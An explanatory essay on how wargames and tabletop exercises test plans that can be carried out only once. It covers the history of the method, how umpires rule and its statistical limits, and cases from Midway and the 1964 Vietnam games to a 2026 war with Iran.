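# Wargames and Tabletop Exercises as Tests of Plans That Can Be Carried Out Only Once

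## What a wargame is and why some plans can be tried only in one

A wargame is a contest in which people make decisions for opposing sides in a war or crisis, and rules or umpires determine the results without any real fighting. Armies and navies have played wargames for two centuries to train officers and look for faults in plans. Companies, emergency services and aid organisations now play them too. A tabletop exercise is a similar method, a guided discussion in which officials talk through their response to an unfolding emergency, often with nobody playing an opponent. People use both when they have to judge a plan before they can see it work.

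Trying a plan is usually a better way to judge it than playing a wargame. Engineers can park loaded lorries on a new bridge before it opens, measure how far the deck sinks, and stiffen it if it sinks too far. An invasion can't be tested this way. It happens once, in one season, with the weapons, alliances and commanders of that year, and an attacker whose landing fails cannot bring the same army back a week later with a corrected plan. The same is true of blockades and of a country's response to a pandemic, since the next pandemic will involve another virus, another government and a public that remembers the last one. A "one-shot plan" is any plan that its owners can carry out for real only once, so that trial runs cannot correct it.

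Parts of a one-shot plan do allow tests. A navy can time the loading of a transport ship or fire a missile at an old hull. What it cannot do in advance is run the parts together against the people who want them to fail. The load on a bridge doesn't go looking for the weakest girder. A defending general does, and he moves his reserves once he sees where the landing is coming. (A virus doesn't plan, but it mutates, and people change their behaviour when governments issue rules, so a pandemic plan has a moving target too.)

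McHugh (1966) wrote in *Fundamentals of War Gaming*, his textbook for the US Naval War College, that officers cannot practise their profession in peacetime, and that when war comes they may rise quickly to posts far beyond their experience. Wargames developed as a way round this lack of practice.

The first wargame that an army adopted for serious work was Prussian. In 1824 Lieutenant Georg Heinrich von Reisswitz showed his Kriegsspiel ("wargame") to senior generals in Berlin. In earlier games, players moved pieces from square to square, as in chess. Reisswitz used accurate topographical maps, and his players handed written orders for their troops to an umpire. The umpire moved the pieces as he thought real soldiers would have carried out the orders, kept hidden units off the map, and rolled dice for casualties. Karl von Müffling, the chief of the general staff, called it "a school for war".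 According to *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019), a short history of the game, within a few weeks he obtained a royal order that every regiment should have a set and play regularly in the winter months.

Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, collected the surviving rulebooks and counted 18 between 1824 and 1903, all by serving Prussian officers. She found that only a very small number did away with dice completely, although the usual account is that umpires dropped dice and tables in the 1870s and ruled by judgement alone. Foreign armies paid little attention to the game until Prussia defeated France in 1870–71. The British, the Americans and others then translated the rules or wrote their own.

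### Wargames and their neighbours

People use the word "wargame" for several different activities, so evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another. In *War Gamers' Handbook*, Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues adopt the analyst Peter Perla's definition for their department at the Naval War College. Perla defines a wargame as a model of warfare that involves no activity by actual forces, and in which the players' decisions for opposing sides both shape events and respond to them.

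The condition about actual forces rules out field exercises, in which real troops and vehicles move over the ground, though McHugh noted that people in and out of the services often call those war games too. A field exercise yields facts that a map cannot supply, such as how long a tired company takes to bridge a river. But safety rules, borders and training aims limit what its commanders may try, whereas a commander in a wargame can lose a fleet and start again.

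A computer simulation differs from a wargame in having no players. It can run the same battle thousands of times overnight, which no group of officers can do. But its programmers have to write every decision rule before the run starts, so neither side can do anything they did not provide for. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* excludes such runs from its definition of a wargame unless human players make the decisions that drive them. Many wargames do use a computer to calculate combat losses, as others use dice.

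Tabletop exercises are harder to distinguish from wargames. Suppose health officials announce that they will deliver masks to every hospital within three days. In a typical tabletop exercise, the facilitator notes this and moves to the next page of a scenario written weeks earlier. In a wargame, an umpire rules on whether the masks arrived (perhaps another country has bought the stock), and the officials must deal with the result on the next turn. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the political scientist Rex Brynen warns about the difference between seminar games, which are discussion-based wargames, and scenario discussions that have no adversary and in which actions have no consequences over time.

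In practice, people use the term "wargame" loosely. NATO Allied Command Transformation counts the seminar game as a wargame even though nobody formally decides the results, and Burns and colleagues describe a "tabletop exercise" for a mine-warfare staff as one of their war games. An event's name is therefore a poor guide, and it is better to ask whether anyone was trying to make the plan fail and whether the players' choices changed what happened next.

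### The parts of a game

A game starts from a scenario, which sets out who is fighting, over what, with which forces, and on what date. Blue is the side whose plan is under test, and Red opposes it. They often sit in separate rooms, and each sees only what its own scouts and spies would have seen. William McCarty Little, who introduced wargaming to the Naval War College, wrote in 1912 that wargaming's power lay in "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room". Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, similarly favors human opponents because they put the hardest obstacles in the way of a plan.

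A control cell runs the game. Its staff set the limits, keep time and introduce events, called injects, such as a storm, a leak to the press or an ally closing its ports. They also normally adjudicate, which means deciding the results of the players' moves. Umpires can use fixed rules and dice, a computer model, their own professional judgement, or a mixture in which they may overrule the dice. In some games the players instead argue until they agree on a likely result.

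Halstead's *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars* describes a British army game of 1905 about a German attack through Belgium. In each turn, the players received an intelligence report on the results of their last orders and wrote new ones, and the umpires worked out what happened. They did this nine times. After the last turn of a wargame, players and staff review what happened and why. The UK Ministry of Defence advises keeping a log of lessons throughout the game, because people have forgotten them by the end.

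A wargame's value as a test depends heavily on how much freedom Red has. In free play, each side may do whatever it could do in reality, and either may win. In scripted play, the control cell fixes moves or results in advance, or overrides those it does not want. Many formats fall between these two. Burns and colleagues describe games in which a single team faces prewritten events, games in which the control cell invents events as it goes to force particular decisions, and games between two competing teams under rules that range from restrictive to entirely free.

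McHugh noted that in some games the director may reverse an umpire's assessment, add new units mid-game, or raise and lower the effectiveness of weapons. NATO Allied Command Transformation acknowledges that in many wargames the director partly or completely controls Red. Such control is often sensible in training, since a staff cannot practise evacuating casualties if there are none. It is dangerous when testing a plan, because the organisers can use it to rescue the plan. That accusation is at the centre of the dispute over Millennium Challenge 2002, a very large US military exercise.

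### Training, exploring, testing

Whether a constrained Red matters depends on what the game is for. Some games train officers by giving them experience, some explore a problem that nobody yet understands well enough to plan for, and some test an existing plan. Burns and colleagues call exploratory games inductive, because they start without an idea and analysts look for patterns in what the players did. They call testing games deductive, because they start from an idea or a plan and analysts collect observations that support or refute it.

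Real games mix these purposes, which has caused trouble for historians. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German general staff until 1906, ran regular exercises for his officers. From 1999 onwards the historian Terence Zuber used surviving records of such exercises to argue that the famous Schlieffen Plan, the sweep through Belgium to encircle the French, had never been a real war plan. His opponents replied that the exercises were training and had no particular connection with war plans. Halstead sides with the opponents, partly because the scenarios did not match the deployment plans of the same years. One scenario from late 1905 put seven-eighths of the army in the east against Russia, but the plan for a two-front war that the staff drafted soon afterwards did not. The general staff also kept the exercises less secret than the real plans, circulating the exercise records fairly widely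 but burning most or all copies of the plans when they expired.

In 1905 Schlieffen tested his plan in a private game with his most senior staff. He commanded the German side and swung its right wing through Belgium and across the Seine west of Paris. After the first playing, his subordinates prepared four French counterattacks. They played three, reviewed the results, altered the French plans and played again. The historian Gerhard Gross argues that Schlieffen deliberately left out the French reply he thought most dangerous, which would be a serious flaw in an otherwise good procedure.

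### How a staff games a course of action

A simpler version of that procedure is now routine. The UK Ministry of Defence says that gaming courses of action, or candidate plans, is probably the most common kind of wargaming in defence. In the United States, according to the naval-affairs site CIMSEC, it is Step 4 of the official planning process in the joint planning manual, before planners compare the plans and the commander chooses one.

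The staff breaks each course of action into events, such as a river crossing or the seizure of a port, and plays each event in the same three steps. Someone speaking for Blue states the action, including what moves, when, and with what support. Someone speaking for Red, often the staff's intelligence officer, states the reaction, and Blue then gives its counteraction. The staff estimates the losses and the time and supplies used, records them along with any decision the commander would have to make at that point, and starts the next event from the resulting position. If the counteraction needs a reserve battalion that the plan has already committed elsewhere, the staff has found a fault while it is still easy to fix.

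A staff should do this at least twice for each plan, once against what the enemy will most likely do and once against the worst he could do. The Marine Corps Association's *What if…?* lists among the benefits a clearer picture of both, a test of how the enemy would react to planned deceptions, and discussions that help the staff respond quickly when the real operation goes off course. Red in these sessions is generally a colleague at the same table who knows the whole plan and has other duties, unlike McCarty Little's enemy, who sits in the next room.

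### One turn, with numbers

Suppose a Blue staff is gaming a plan to supply an island. In the action, ten ships sail past a coastal missile battery in one night. In the reaction, the battery fires on all of them. To adjudicate, the umpire rolls a six-sided die for each ship, and the ship sinks on a 1.

On average Blue loses 10 × 1/6 ships, or about 1.7. The chance of losing exactly *k* ships is C(10, *k*) × (1/6)^*k* × (5/6)^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* ships sink. This formula gives the following spread.

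| Ships lost | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 4 or more | 7% |

About one playing in six ends with the convoy intact. The staff in that game will probably dismiss the battery as a nuisance, and its counteraction is to send the next convoy the same way. About one playing in fourteen ends with four or more ships sunk, and that staff stops the convoys and asks for air strikes. Both staffs play the same plan under the same rules. Tom Mouat, who commands the British armed forces' wargaming school, warns against concluding "I won; therefore, the game is good!", and against the reverse.

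A single run of a wargame produces only one of many possible results, so it can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. For this reason, the UK Ministry of Defence warns against drawing false lessons from a single run. It advises playing several times and preferring small, cheap, frequent games. Even a staff that plays this crossing ten times has only about an even chance (51%) of seeing a loss of four or more ships at least once.

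Turnitsa points out that methods of adjudication differ in how much chance can influence the result. An umpire could stop rolling dice and deduct two ships every time. The game would run faster and the results would stop fluctuating, but players would no longer see the disaster that bad rolls can produce. The UK Ministry of Defence complains that umpires who nudge results towards the average can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck.

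This one crossing doesn't need a game, since the arithmetic gives the whole table in a minute. A game is useful because of what the arithmetic leaves out. Red may hold its fire, let the supply ships through and wait for the troopships. Blue may guess this and send empty hulls first. Those choices vary as different people play, and no formula gives their odds. The one in six is itself only an estimate, and a wrong estimate will still produce believable losses, which is one way to get what Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls "valid-looking garbage". If the true figure were two in six, the chance of losing four or more ships would be 44%, not 7%.

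## What a game can and cannot show about a plan

A commander who suspects that the battery may hold its fire for the troopships can prepare for that without playing a game. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, based his case for games on the replies a commander cannot prepare for because he has never thought of them. In a 1987 essay, Schelling wrote that nobody, however rigorous his analysis, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him", and called this an impossibility theorem. Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes the essay at length.

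Schelling acknowledged that games have other advantages. They hold people's attention, and players learn the streets of Berlin faster than they would by studying a map. Officials can also try out policies they are not yet ready to propose seriously. But he thought only the theorem gave a reason in principle why ordinary analysis could not reach the same findings.

The theorem is about one person's imagination. Adding a second person to play Red only partly overcomes the limit, because some things would never occur to him either. Peter Perla and Ed McGrady, analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, write in *Why Wargaming Works* (2011) that even expert Red teams are "slaves to their own worldviews". They imagine a game about the American war in Iraq. Its designers would include insurgents, allies and the repair of public services, but would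 be unlikely to include Abu Ghraib, the prison where American guards abused Iraqi detainees, although the scandal changed how the Arab world saw the United States. Each new opponent adds to the list of possible replies, but nobody can tell when the list is complete.

Having a colleague review a plan is much cheaper than running a game, but a colleague who has read the whole plan is poorly placed to judge how it will look to an opponent who hasn't. The intelligence officer who speaks for Red at the planning table has the same handicap. Schelling's definition of a game, from the 1960s, addresses this problem by requiring at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows what the other is planning. A Horse of Peas (2007), a blog on political and military gaming, quotes his analogy of a picture with a face hidden in it. The person who drew the picture cannot judge how hard the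 face is to find, because he can't stop seeing it, so he has to show it to somebody else. Plans that depend on deception or signals have the same difficulty. When President Kennedy blockaded Cuba in 1962, he was partly trying to show the Soviet leader how seriously he took the missiles there. The officials who devised that message were badly placed to judge how it would look to someone who had not been in the room.

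### The quarrel at RAND

Not all of Schelling's colleagues agreed. In 1964 he, Robert Levine and William Jones argued about crisis games in drafts they circulated within RAND, a research institute that advised the US armed forces. In these games, small teams played governments in a confrontation, usually between the United States and the Soviet Union. Levine thought the arguments were still fresh enough in 1991 to publish the whole exchange as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later*.

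Levine complained that games feel like evidence but are not. Players spend days in one scenario, and it becomes more real to them than the scenarios they did not play, so a merely plausible course of events comes to seem probable. The scenario is "ersatz history", which may differ greatly from the present. The players are "ersatz people", because an American analyst playing a Soviet minister does not share the minister's career, beliefs or fears. Levine also warned that readers may well take a game's result for proof that a policy works if its wording leaves them room to.

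Jones, who ran games at RAND for decades, answered the criticism about history by arguing that a designer could start with current news and add only future equipment. He wrote that the Arab-Israeli conflict and the dispute between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus would probably still exist in 1970, and they did. He acknowledged that such games were an imperfect guide to future forces, but he trusted no other method more and thought that preparing to fight the last war again was worse.

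This is a fair defence of games as preparation, but it leaves Levine's objection to games as evidence mostly unanswered. RAND's own record gave him some support. *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975) compared earlier RAND games with later events. It traced the differences mainly to unforeseen changes in policy and technology, too limited a menu of choices for players, and games that let players retire old weapons and develop new ones unrealistically fast. The limited menu is an example of Schelling's theorem applied to the designers, who could offer only the options they had thought of. Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran political games for senior officials at MIT, similarly argued in a 1984 article, which A Horse of Peas also quotes, that whoever writes the opening situation makes the "controlling prediction" before play begins.

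### Why players believe what they have played

Levine's worry matters more because people tend not to forget games quickly. According to the public-education site PolicyEd, senior officials often rely on lessons from games they once played, and a vivid game can persuade them far more than a model can.

Perla and McGrady try to explain why. In the account they take from psychology, a reader of fiction first believes what is on the page, then sorts the true from the invented by a slower process. How hard he works at the sorting depends on whether he has to act on what he has read. A player has to, unlike someone reading a novel, because the other side is waiting for his orders and he must explain them to people he may work with in real life. He also helps to write the story and must answer for how it turns out. Perla and McGrady call this "story-living", and think it gives players a synthetic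 experience closer to real life than any book or film.

They admit that their experimental support is thin. In one study, students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he was the first president than students who had read a plain one. They write that this "doesn't prove much". They also describe how *The Cobra Event*, a novel about biological terrorism, affected President Clinton more than official reports on the same threat had. He asked intelligence experts whether the novel was credible, and in 1998, after the White House had also run a wargame on the subject, he asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism.

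If the account is right, it is a reason to be wary of games as well as to use them, because a false story would affect players in the same way. Perla and McGrady give the example of Dark Winter, a two-day game in June 2001 that put former governors and officials in charge of a smallpox outbreak, with the former senator Sam Nunn playing the president. The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, a rate that Perla and McGrady consider wrong and that made the epidemic almost unstoppable. Nunn then told Congress that the game had convinced him the country was unprepared. He may have been right, but the strength of his conviction is not evidence that he was, because a game with a better infection rate could have shaken him just as badly.

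### An upper limit on the worst case

So a game's hold on its players says nothing about whether the plan is sound. A little notation makes it easier to see what the results can say. Write *v*(*p*, *o*) for the result when Blue carries out plan *p* against opponent *o*, with higher numbers better for Blue. An opponent here means a complete way of resisting, including how Red would react to each thing Blue might do. Let *O* be the set of all the opponents that the real enemy could turn out to be. The plan's worst case is

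*W*(*p*) = the minimum of *v*(*p*, *o*) over every *o* in *O*.

Red's players have time to try only a few of these opponents. Call that smaller set *T*. If the umpires judge every result correctly, the worst result on the game's record is

*G*(*p*) = the minimum of *v*(*p*, *o*) over every *o* in *T*.

Everything in *T* is also in *O*, so *G*(*p*) is an upper limit on the worst case, *W*(*p*). Suppose a plan to run ten supply ships to an island has these true average results against three replies.

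| Red's reply | Ships that arrive | Did Red try it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire on the ships on the first night | 8 | Yes |
| Wait, then fire at close range | 6 | Yes |
| Mine the harbour entrance | 1 | No |

The worst case recorded in this game is six ships, while the true worst case is one. Another round could lower the recorded figure if someone on Red thought of mines, but further play could never raise it. A game can therefore reveal a flaw in a plan but cannot show that the plan has none.

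If *O* includes an enemy who knows the whole plan in advance and has unlimited mines, almost any plan will fail and the staff will learn nothing. Somebody therefore has to decide which opponents are possible, using intelligence about the enemy's weapons, habits and knowledge that a game cannot supply. Any mistake in that decision may carry over into the game, because the people who decide what the real enemy could do often also decide what Red may do.

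### When the umpire is wrong

The reasoning so far assumes that umpires adjudicate accurately. In practice they record *v* plus some error, and when the error is large, the limit no longer holds in either direction.

Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, calls such errors "game artifacts". These are defects in the simulation that break the link between what players decide and what happens to them, as when an umpire looks up a missile strike in the wrong table. Some come from the players. If organisers forbid Red certain reasonable moves, the Red players may stop trying, and *T* then shrinks to the moves they still bother to make. Players on both sides also take more risks than they would with real lives, partly because the game has a last move and they need not save anything for afterwards.

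Rubel watched an artifact produce a false success in the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, which was about commanders who could decide very quickly with the help of networked computers. The game's directors pressed a small cell of experts, who played the national leadership, to decide fast and aggressively. They did, which let Blue's commanders strike first and win overwhelmingly. The official report praised speed of command. Rubel thinks no real government would have behaved as the cell did, so the victory was not evidence for speed of command.

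A game can just as easily appear to reveal a flaw that doesn't exist. Rubel imagines two games in which Red sinks several ships of a new type. In one, the umpires were studying how well the ship could defend itself. In the other, they sank a few on purpose to see how the staff handled reports of losses. Anyone who compared the two records would conclude that the ship was vulnerable, even though only the first game tested its defenses.

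Dice can have the same effect without anybody intending it. In a game at the college, a small Red force needed a one or a two on a ten-sided die to score a hit. It rolled five hits in a row, which happens about three times in ten thousand, and wrecked a much larger Blue fleet. One of the Blue players complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" Rubel has some sympathy with the complaint, and doubts that five such pieces of bad luck would come in a row in a real battle.

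Umpires who smooth away every unlucky result can hide a plan's exposure to bad luck, as the UK Ministry of Defence warned, but the worst result in a record also tends to be worse than the true worst case. Suppose two replies by Red would each leave Blue with six ships, and each of the umpire's rulings is independently off by two, up or down with equal chance. The chance that both errors favour Blue is one in four, and the worst recorded result is then eight. Otherwise it is four. The worst recorded result therefore averages five, although the umpire is unbiased and the true figure is six. As Red tries more replies, the worst recorded result falls further below the true figure on average.

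The staff can guard against a false flaw more easily than against a missed one. If mines close the harbour in the game, the staff can ask naval engineers how many mines that would take, whether the enemy has them and how long sweeping would last. None of these answers depends on the umpire. If the game reveals no flaw, the engineers have nothing specific to check. The most useful result of a game is therefore a particular way the plan could fail, which somebody can then check by other means.

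Rubel concludes that knowledge from games is "indicative", meaning that it points to possibilities and to likely links between cause and effect. He gives more weight to outcomes when umpires follow fixed and realistic rules from start to finish. In freely umpired games, the staff sometimes decide what situation they need for the next move, then work backwards to a battle that would have produced it. He thinks these games can still expose defects in a plan but cannot show who would win.

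A working group of the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defence analysts, proposes in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) that the opposite of a valid and useful game is one that looks valid and misleads the person who relies on it. The group's first piece of advice is to make sure that Blue can lose. If the umpires would award Blue the win whatever Red did, a bad plan would win as surely as a good one. Controllers raise the same doubt about what a win shows when they overrule results, as they did in Millennium Challenge 2002 by restoring sunken ships. The group also advises that the game's sponsor play Red, and never play Blue or act as umpire.

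### Counting clean games

Most games are run only once. A plan that has survived twenty games seems safer than one that has survived a single game, and under strict conditions the arithmetic supports this.

Suppose the plan fails in a fraction *f* of all the games that could be played, and that the games are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next. The chance of *n* games in a row without a failure is (1 − *f*)^*n*. If *f* is high, a long clean run is unlikely. Statisticians often take one in twenty as the point at which a result becomes too unlikely to accept, so the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean run is the one for which

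(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

| Games with no failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

At 95% confidence, a plan that succeeds in a single game could still fail up to nineteen times in twenty. After twenty successes in twenty games, it could still fail about one time in seven. Bringing that upper limit below 1% takes 299 games without a failure, more than any staff could play with people around a map.

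The same calculation applies to failure. If the plan fails in the only game anyone plays, a commander can conclude, to the same standard, only that its failure rate is above 5%. One failure is therefore no more informative statistically than one success, and it is more useful only because players can see why the plan failed.

Even these weak limits are too optimistic, because real games are not independent. Rubel describes a large military organisation that tried to combine the findings of many games, giving more weight to those that came up more often. But the sponsors kept inviting the same senior experts, who made the same remarks at each game, so the system counted one person's opinion several times. Games also reuse scenarios and combat tables. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone in the pool of Red players has the same blind spot, and that the real enemy is certain to spot what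 they miss. The chance of twenty clean games is then at least 50%, and so is the chance of two hundred. It can fall below 50% only if different people play.

Blue's revisions also make it harder to count how often a plan survives. When a staff finds a flaw, it fixes the plan, and the fixed plan has not yet survived any games. The best Red players remember what failed last time and try something else. This is excellent for finding flaws, as in Schlieffen's private game of 1905, but useless for estimating a survival rate, because the games depend on one another by design. A staff has to choose between searching for the reply that breaks the plan and measuring how often an unchanged plan survives. For a plan it can use only once, searching is usually the better use of its time.

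Even if a staff did manage twenty independent games with twenty fresh Red teams, the 14% would be a limit only on how often the plan fails against the kind of people who play Red, who are mostly the planners' own countrymen and colleagues. That limit may not apply to the real enemy, who has his own doctrine and perhaps months to study the problem, and who may be more cautious than players who know that nobody will die. Bloomfield thought that a knowledgeable outsider could often approximate the options another government would consider, but he also remarked on an American habit of crediting foreigners with Western ways of reasoning. Even the same person may well decide differently at the same point of an identical game, according to *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where “Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better”?* (2024), a paper on the theory of games.

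### Whether games can be science

Some political scientists think that better design would fix much of this. In a 2021 article, Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider argued that games come closer to real decisions than surveys do, because experienced players deal with each other and live with the consequences of their choices. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, welcomes the argument but warns that games may still not be close enough, because it is "still a leap" from a game about the destruction of cities to how leaders would behave if the cities were real. She favours running matched sets of games that differ in one feature of the scenario, so that researchers can isolate its effect. She also wants to know more about the umpires, who work in a hurry and out of sight, and sometimes steer the game where they want it to go.

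Cost is an obstacle to this programme. Players' backgrounds differ and their moods change from day to day. According to an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, accounting for all such factors would take too many experiments for even a well-funded game with human players.

David Banks, who directs the academic work of the Wargaming Network at King's College London, makes a more basic objection in *Admitting what we know & knowing what that means* (2025). He accepts that most games, with their loose rules and few repetitions, fail the tests that experimenters set, but he thinks these are often the wrong tests. A historian can learn something by explaining why a single battle went as it did, and an analyst can learn from a single game in the same way. Other games might show how several causes combine to produce a result, or help analysts break a confused problem into its parts. On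 his research page, *wargaming research*, Banks adds that making games fit the form of an experiment removes most of what makes them distinctive, including immersion and the umpire.

Banks's position looks right for finding flaws, since a single playing can show that a plan has committed its reserve battalion twice. When the purpose is to evaluate strategies, however, his own scheme calls for a rigid design and a typical scenario, which is much closer to an experiment, so he does not offer a way around the arithmetic. He is also uneasy about the experts whose judgement is supposed to make loose rules safe, and calls their reliability largely untested. The professional designers he interviewed worried about how experts are chosen but were unable or unwilling to do much about it.

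He argues, partly from history, that the experimental standard must be too narrow because it cannot explain why some of the most famous wargames produced meaningful results. This argument depends on whether those games did produce meaningful results, and on how many forgotten games led to equally confident conclusions that turned out to be wrong.

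## Games that were followed by the real event

Defenders of wargaming most often cite the games in which US naval officers practiced for war with Japan. Students at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, played more than 300 games from 1919 to 1941, moving model ships across a floor that represented the ocean. Japan, code-named Orange, was the enemy in most of the longer campaigns. In the early ones, the American side usually sent its battle fleet straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines. The fleet tended to arrive damaged and thousands of miles from any dock that could repair it. By the mid-1930s, players were more often seizing islands on the way and building bases there. The historian Michael Vlahos, who studied the college's records, gives the games part of the credit for this change in American thinking.

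Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had studied at the Naval War College and later commanded the Pacific Fleet, overstated how well its games had anticipated the war with Japan. He said in 1960 that officers had played out the war there in so many ways that nothing in it came as a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics". Until 1943 American commanders did not know how far Japan's best torpedo could run, and they lost ships in the night battles around Guadalcanal as a result. The Americans' own submarine torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the navy took almost two years to correct this. Umpires could hardly have exposed either problem, because they depended on the navy's own estimates of what weapons could do.

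The United States did not carry out a plan it had gamed either. Japan crippled the American battleships at Pearl Harbor on the first day. By then the planners had replaced their plan for a war with Japan alone with one that put Germany first, and General Douglas MacArthur led a second advance from Australia. Only the central Pacific campaign, which went through the Gilbert, Marshall and Mariana islands from November 1943, looks much like the later games. Nimitz's remark makes more sense as a comment on the players than on the plan. Almost every American admiral had been through the Naval War College, so over twenty years the same group of people had faced many different situations in games. That supports using games for training, but it has little bearing on whether one game, or five, can vet one plan.

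### The carriers that came back to life

Japan's games before the Battle of Midway in June 1942 are the usual warning against cheating in wargames. An article by the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for naval officers, gives the common version, in which the umpires cancelled the sinking of several Japanese carriers to avoid offending the senior officers who had planned the battle. The Americans sank those carriers in the battle a month later.

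The story of the Japanese wargame of the Midway operation comes mainly from a memoir by two Japanese naval aviators, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. In the game, bombers from the American base on Midway attacked the Japanese fleet. Okumiya, who was an umpire, rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink two carriers, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, cut the hits to three, which sank only the *Kaga*. The *Kaga* then reappeared in the next game, about the invasion of Fiji and New Caledonia.

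Peter Perla pointed out that Ugaki's ruling was closer to what happened than the dice result was. In the real battle, aircraft based on Midway did not hit any Japanese carriers. Dive-bombers from American carriers sank all four. Japanese planners had assumed that the American carriers would still be in Hawaii, but the Americans had read enough of Japan's coded messages to be waiting north-east of Midway.

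The memoir also describes a more useful moment, when Ugaki asked what the carrier force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank while its aircraft were away bombing Midway. The answer was vague, so Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the fleet's commander, wanted half the strike aircraft kept back and armed to attack ships. During the battle, the carrier commander ordered these aircraft rearmed to bomb the island again, then had to reverse the order when a scout reported American ships.

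The players had found the fault that mattered in a plan that Japan then carried out with few changes. The fleet's leaders tried to fix it with an instruction, but their own commander set that instruction aside under pressure. The evidence about the games also calls for some caution, because it comes largely from Fuchida's book, and Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed in *Shattered Sword* (2005) that Fuchida was wrong about a central episode of the battle itself.

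### Vietnam and Ukraine

Of the cases here, the Sigma games of 1964 most closely match the plan that followed. The wargaming staff of the US Joint Chiefs ran one in April and another in September to find out whether gradually heavier bombing would make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgents in the South. In the games it did not, because Red's players, Americans playing the Hanoi government, answered each increase by sending more men south. Blue then had to choose between a large ground war and withdrawal. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, took part in September. The bombing campaign began in March 1965, the first American combat troops landed the same month, and by 1968 there were more than half a million American troops in the country.

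*Can War Games Predict Wars?* (Schneider and Kofman, 2026) discusses why games so often confirm what their sponsors already believe. Sigma is a counterexample, but its sponsors went ahead anyway. They had some reasons to doubt the result. Americans had guessed at Hanoi's resolve, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, wanted to bomb hard from the start, which a game about gradual pressure could not test. But a State Department study led by Robert Johnson had reached much the same conclusion earlier that year without a game.

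Whether Ukraine ever tried the plan from its wargames is disputed. According to the Washington Post's reconstruction of December 2023, American, British and Ukrainian officers played eight large tabletop wargames before that summer's counteroffensive. They estimated that in the best case the attacking Ukrainian forces could reach the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days, losing up to 30 or 40 percent of their men and equipment. The offensive began in June and had advanced only about twelve miles by the autumn. Halstead quotes a Ukrainian verdict on the method, "it doesn't work like that now", from a front where drones could detect almost everything that moved.

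Rex Brynen and other wargamers replied that Ukraine had not followed the gamed plan. The Americans had urged a concentrated attack in the south, starting in the spring. Ukraine attacked later, on three parts of the front, and after heavy losses in the first days sent its infantry forward on foot in small groups. The reply is correct, so the outcome is not evidence for or against the games, because nobody knows how a single thrust in April would have fared against the same minefields and drones. An ally may also choose not to follow a plan, and a good game might have included that possibility.

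### Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The American war aims were to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, cut off its allied militias and prevent it from building a nuclear weapon. Jackson (2026) notes in *The Price of Doubt* that none of these aims concerned shipping. On 4 March Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil. Three months later, less than a tenth of the usual commercial traffic was getting through.

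Former officials say their games had shown this repeatedly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), which first ran in the New York Times, quotes Dennis Ross, a senior official under President Obama: "Every single time, the first thing we focused on was the strait". Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who ran or joined several simulated wars with Iran, said nothing the Iranians did had surprised him. These accounts rely on memory, since the games' records are not public, and some of the witnesses are critics of President Trump. But John Bolton, who argued for a war to topple the Iranian regime when he was Trump's adviser, also remembers the strait as central to those discussions, so the main point is probably right.

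Goldenberg (2026), in *I Wargamed Iran for Obama. This Is the Worst-Case Scenario*, draws on fifteen years of wargames about conflict with Iran. Most began with something smaller than an American invasion or bombing campaign, such as an Israeli strike, and Iran retaliated carefully to keep the United States out. Iran stopped holding back once the Americans attacked directly and the regime thought it might not survive.

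*The Most Dangerous War Game Finally Happened*, in The American Spectator, describes an exercise that can be roughly checked against the real event. Gary Anderson ran it from 2011 with his students at George Washington University, who played Iran's main factions after an Israeli attack on its nuclear sites. The students could close the Strait of Hormuz, but in the Obama and Biden years they generally left it open because they expected closure to bring the Americans into the war. In 2025 they chose a massive strike on Israel and kept closure as an option. None of these games included the killing of Iran's leaders.

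"They always close the strait" is therefore true of games that opened with a major American attack. Expectations were much less accurate about how Iran would close it and what else Iran would do. *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* (Ewers and Tabatabai, 2026) compares American assumptions with the first weeks of the war. The table combines its findings with the Inquirer's reporting.

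| What American planners and analysts expected of Iran | What happened |
|---|---|
| It would close the strait in a major war | It did |
| It would do so only as a last resort | It did so within days |
| It would lay dozens or hundreds of mines | It relied mainly on shore-based missiles and drones |
| Closure would stop its own oil exports | It let its own tankers and some favoured ships through, and charged others tolls |
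| It would spare Gulf states that stayed out of the war | It attacked all six Gulf Arab states on the first day |
| Its allied militias would hit back hard | They did little, and the Houthis in Yemen waited a month |
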